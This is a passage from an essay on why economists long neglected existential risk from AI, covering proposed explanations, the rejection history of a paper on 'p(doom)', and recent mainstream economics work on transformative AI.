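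Economists may also have avoided the subject out of ethical caution. Noy and Noy say that economists prefer to infer values from behaviour, for example by taking the discount rate from investment returns, and to leave explicit moral judgements to others. But Shulman and Thornley justified large spending on prevention while giving future generations no weight, using the same value of a statistical life that regulators use. Few economists made that calculation, though they could have done so decades ago. Noy and Noy also point out that most economists already judge policies by adding up everyone's welfare, which should make them more open than most people to arguments about future generations.

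Many economists may think existential risks are too small or speculative to deserve their time, which could be reasonable given how widely forecasts differ. But the leading journals still published little on climate change long after most economists accepted that it was a serious problem, which suggests that doubt about the danger is not the full explanation. Specialist journals did publish thousands of papers on climate change, however, and nothing similar has happened for existential risk. Doubt may explain part of that difference.

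An economist who expects little from AI can still study its dangers. In 2024 Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. The same year, he and Lensman published their model of a technology that could cause a disaster.

Noy and Noy consider two more explanations. The institutions that fund research may not care about the distant future, and most economists may never have heard the case for giving it great weight. Funding and public interest can change what economists study, as the surge of pandemic research in 2020 and 2021 showed. But Noy and Noy reply that most economists would still choose an article in a top-five journal over a large grant. The pandemic does not show whether money alone would change their choice of topics, because it also brought urgency and data.

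Counts of published papers can't distinguish between these explanations, because they leave out the papers that economists abandoned, never started or failed to publish. Researchers could learn more from an experiment in which they send referees summaries of imaginary papers that differ in only one respect and ask which they would recommend for publication.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
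|---|---|
| Rules about method | Referees prefer a formal model to an expert survey on the same danger |
| Unknown probabilities | Referees prefer a model of asteroid strikes to an equally formal model of AI |
| Ethical caution | Referees prefer a paper that counts only people now alive |
| Doubt about the danger | Referees who put the risk higher are more willing to recommend the paper |
| Mistaken beliefs about colleagues | Economists become more willing to work on the subject after learning what others think |

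Several of these results could occur together. For instance, a referee who doubts the danger may demand stronger methods before recommending a paper about it.

### What one paper's rejections reveal

Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* studies how much risk a planner should accept from advanced AI. Growiec says that conference and seminar audiences received it well, but editors rejected it seven times without sending it to referees. *Futures*, an interdisciplinary journal, replied that the topic was outside its scope.

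When an editor finally sent the paper out for review, one referee objected that the probabilities were subjective and lacked empirical support. Other objections were that the definitions of AI safety terms were too abstract and that the assumption that an AI takeover would be irreversible was too absolute. Growiec answers that nobody can use past cases to estimate how likely humanity is to go extinct after losing control of AI, and that the main argument does not depend on any particular probability.

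Noy and Noy would predict the complaint about subjective probabilities. But this is one disappointed author's account of one paper, and a referee could fairly criticise the paper for other reasons, such as the extremely high value it places on being alive. It is also hard to blame economists for the reply from *Futures*, which is not an economics journal. Jehn and colleagues found that it was among the most common outlets for existential risk research.

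Growiec suspects that editors also find the idea of extinction frightening, but offers no direct evidence. Another researcher replied that about ten of their papers on transformative AI had passed peer review after many rejections.

### Where the neglect is ending

In late 2022, Noy and Noy did not expect research on transformative AI to reach the leading journals soon. Within two years, Jones's *The AI Dilemma* and Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* had appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*, a companion to the *American Economic Review* for short papers. Both are theory papers by economists with outstanding reputations, so they provide little evidence of how journals would treat less familiar methods or lesser-known authors. They do fit Noy and Noy's advice to win over senior economists before asking doctoral students to risk their careers.

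The National Bureau of Economic Research, a network of leading American economists, has since produced a volume called *The Economics of Transformative AI*, which includes Jones's chapter on how much to spend on reducing existential risk. The volume brings the subject to mainstream economists, though Noy and Noy write that papers good journals would not take usually end up as book chapters. RePEc, an index of economics research, lists only three papers that cite the chapter, but such indexes are incomplete and the chapter is recent.

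Karger and colleagues, among others, have also recently surveyed economists about what they expect from AI. This suggests that economists now treat powerful AI as a normal subject for forecasting. Growth forecasts do not show how many economists take extinction seriously, since economists who expect the same growth can disagree about the danger.

Progress has been fastest on questions that suit economic theory, such as how much risk faster growth could justify, how quickly to adopt a dangerous technology, and how to design incentives. In 2015 Gabriel Carroll showed that when an employer does not know what a worker can do, the safest contract pays the worker a fixed share of the output. His proof assumes that the worker cannot severely harm the employer. That assumption fails for AI systems, and the UK AI Security Institute has asked economists what the best arrangement would be for them.

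Empirical work on bond yields, digital platforms and surveillance is growing too. But AI changes so quickly that the findings can soon be out of date. Growiec complains that economists may only begin to understand the effects of GPT-3 when people are already using GPT-5.

Economists have made much less progress on how much a given safety measure would lower existential risk, or how likely a regime is to become permanent. Answering those questions will probably take expert judgement, case studies and forecasts, which still do little for an economist's career.

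Because so few people work on these questions, mistakes can also go unnoticed. In a May 2026 lecture, more than a year after the draft with the apparent mismatch of units, Leigh still used the budgets from Jones's spending model to argue that extinction risk deserves serious attention.
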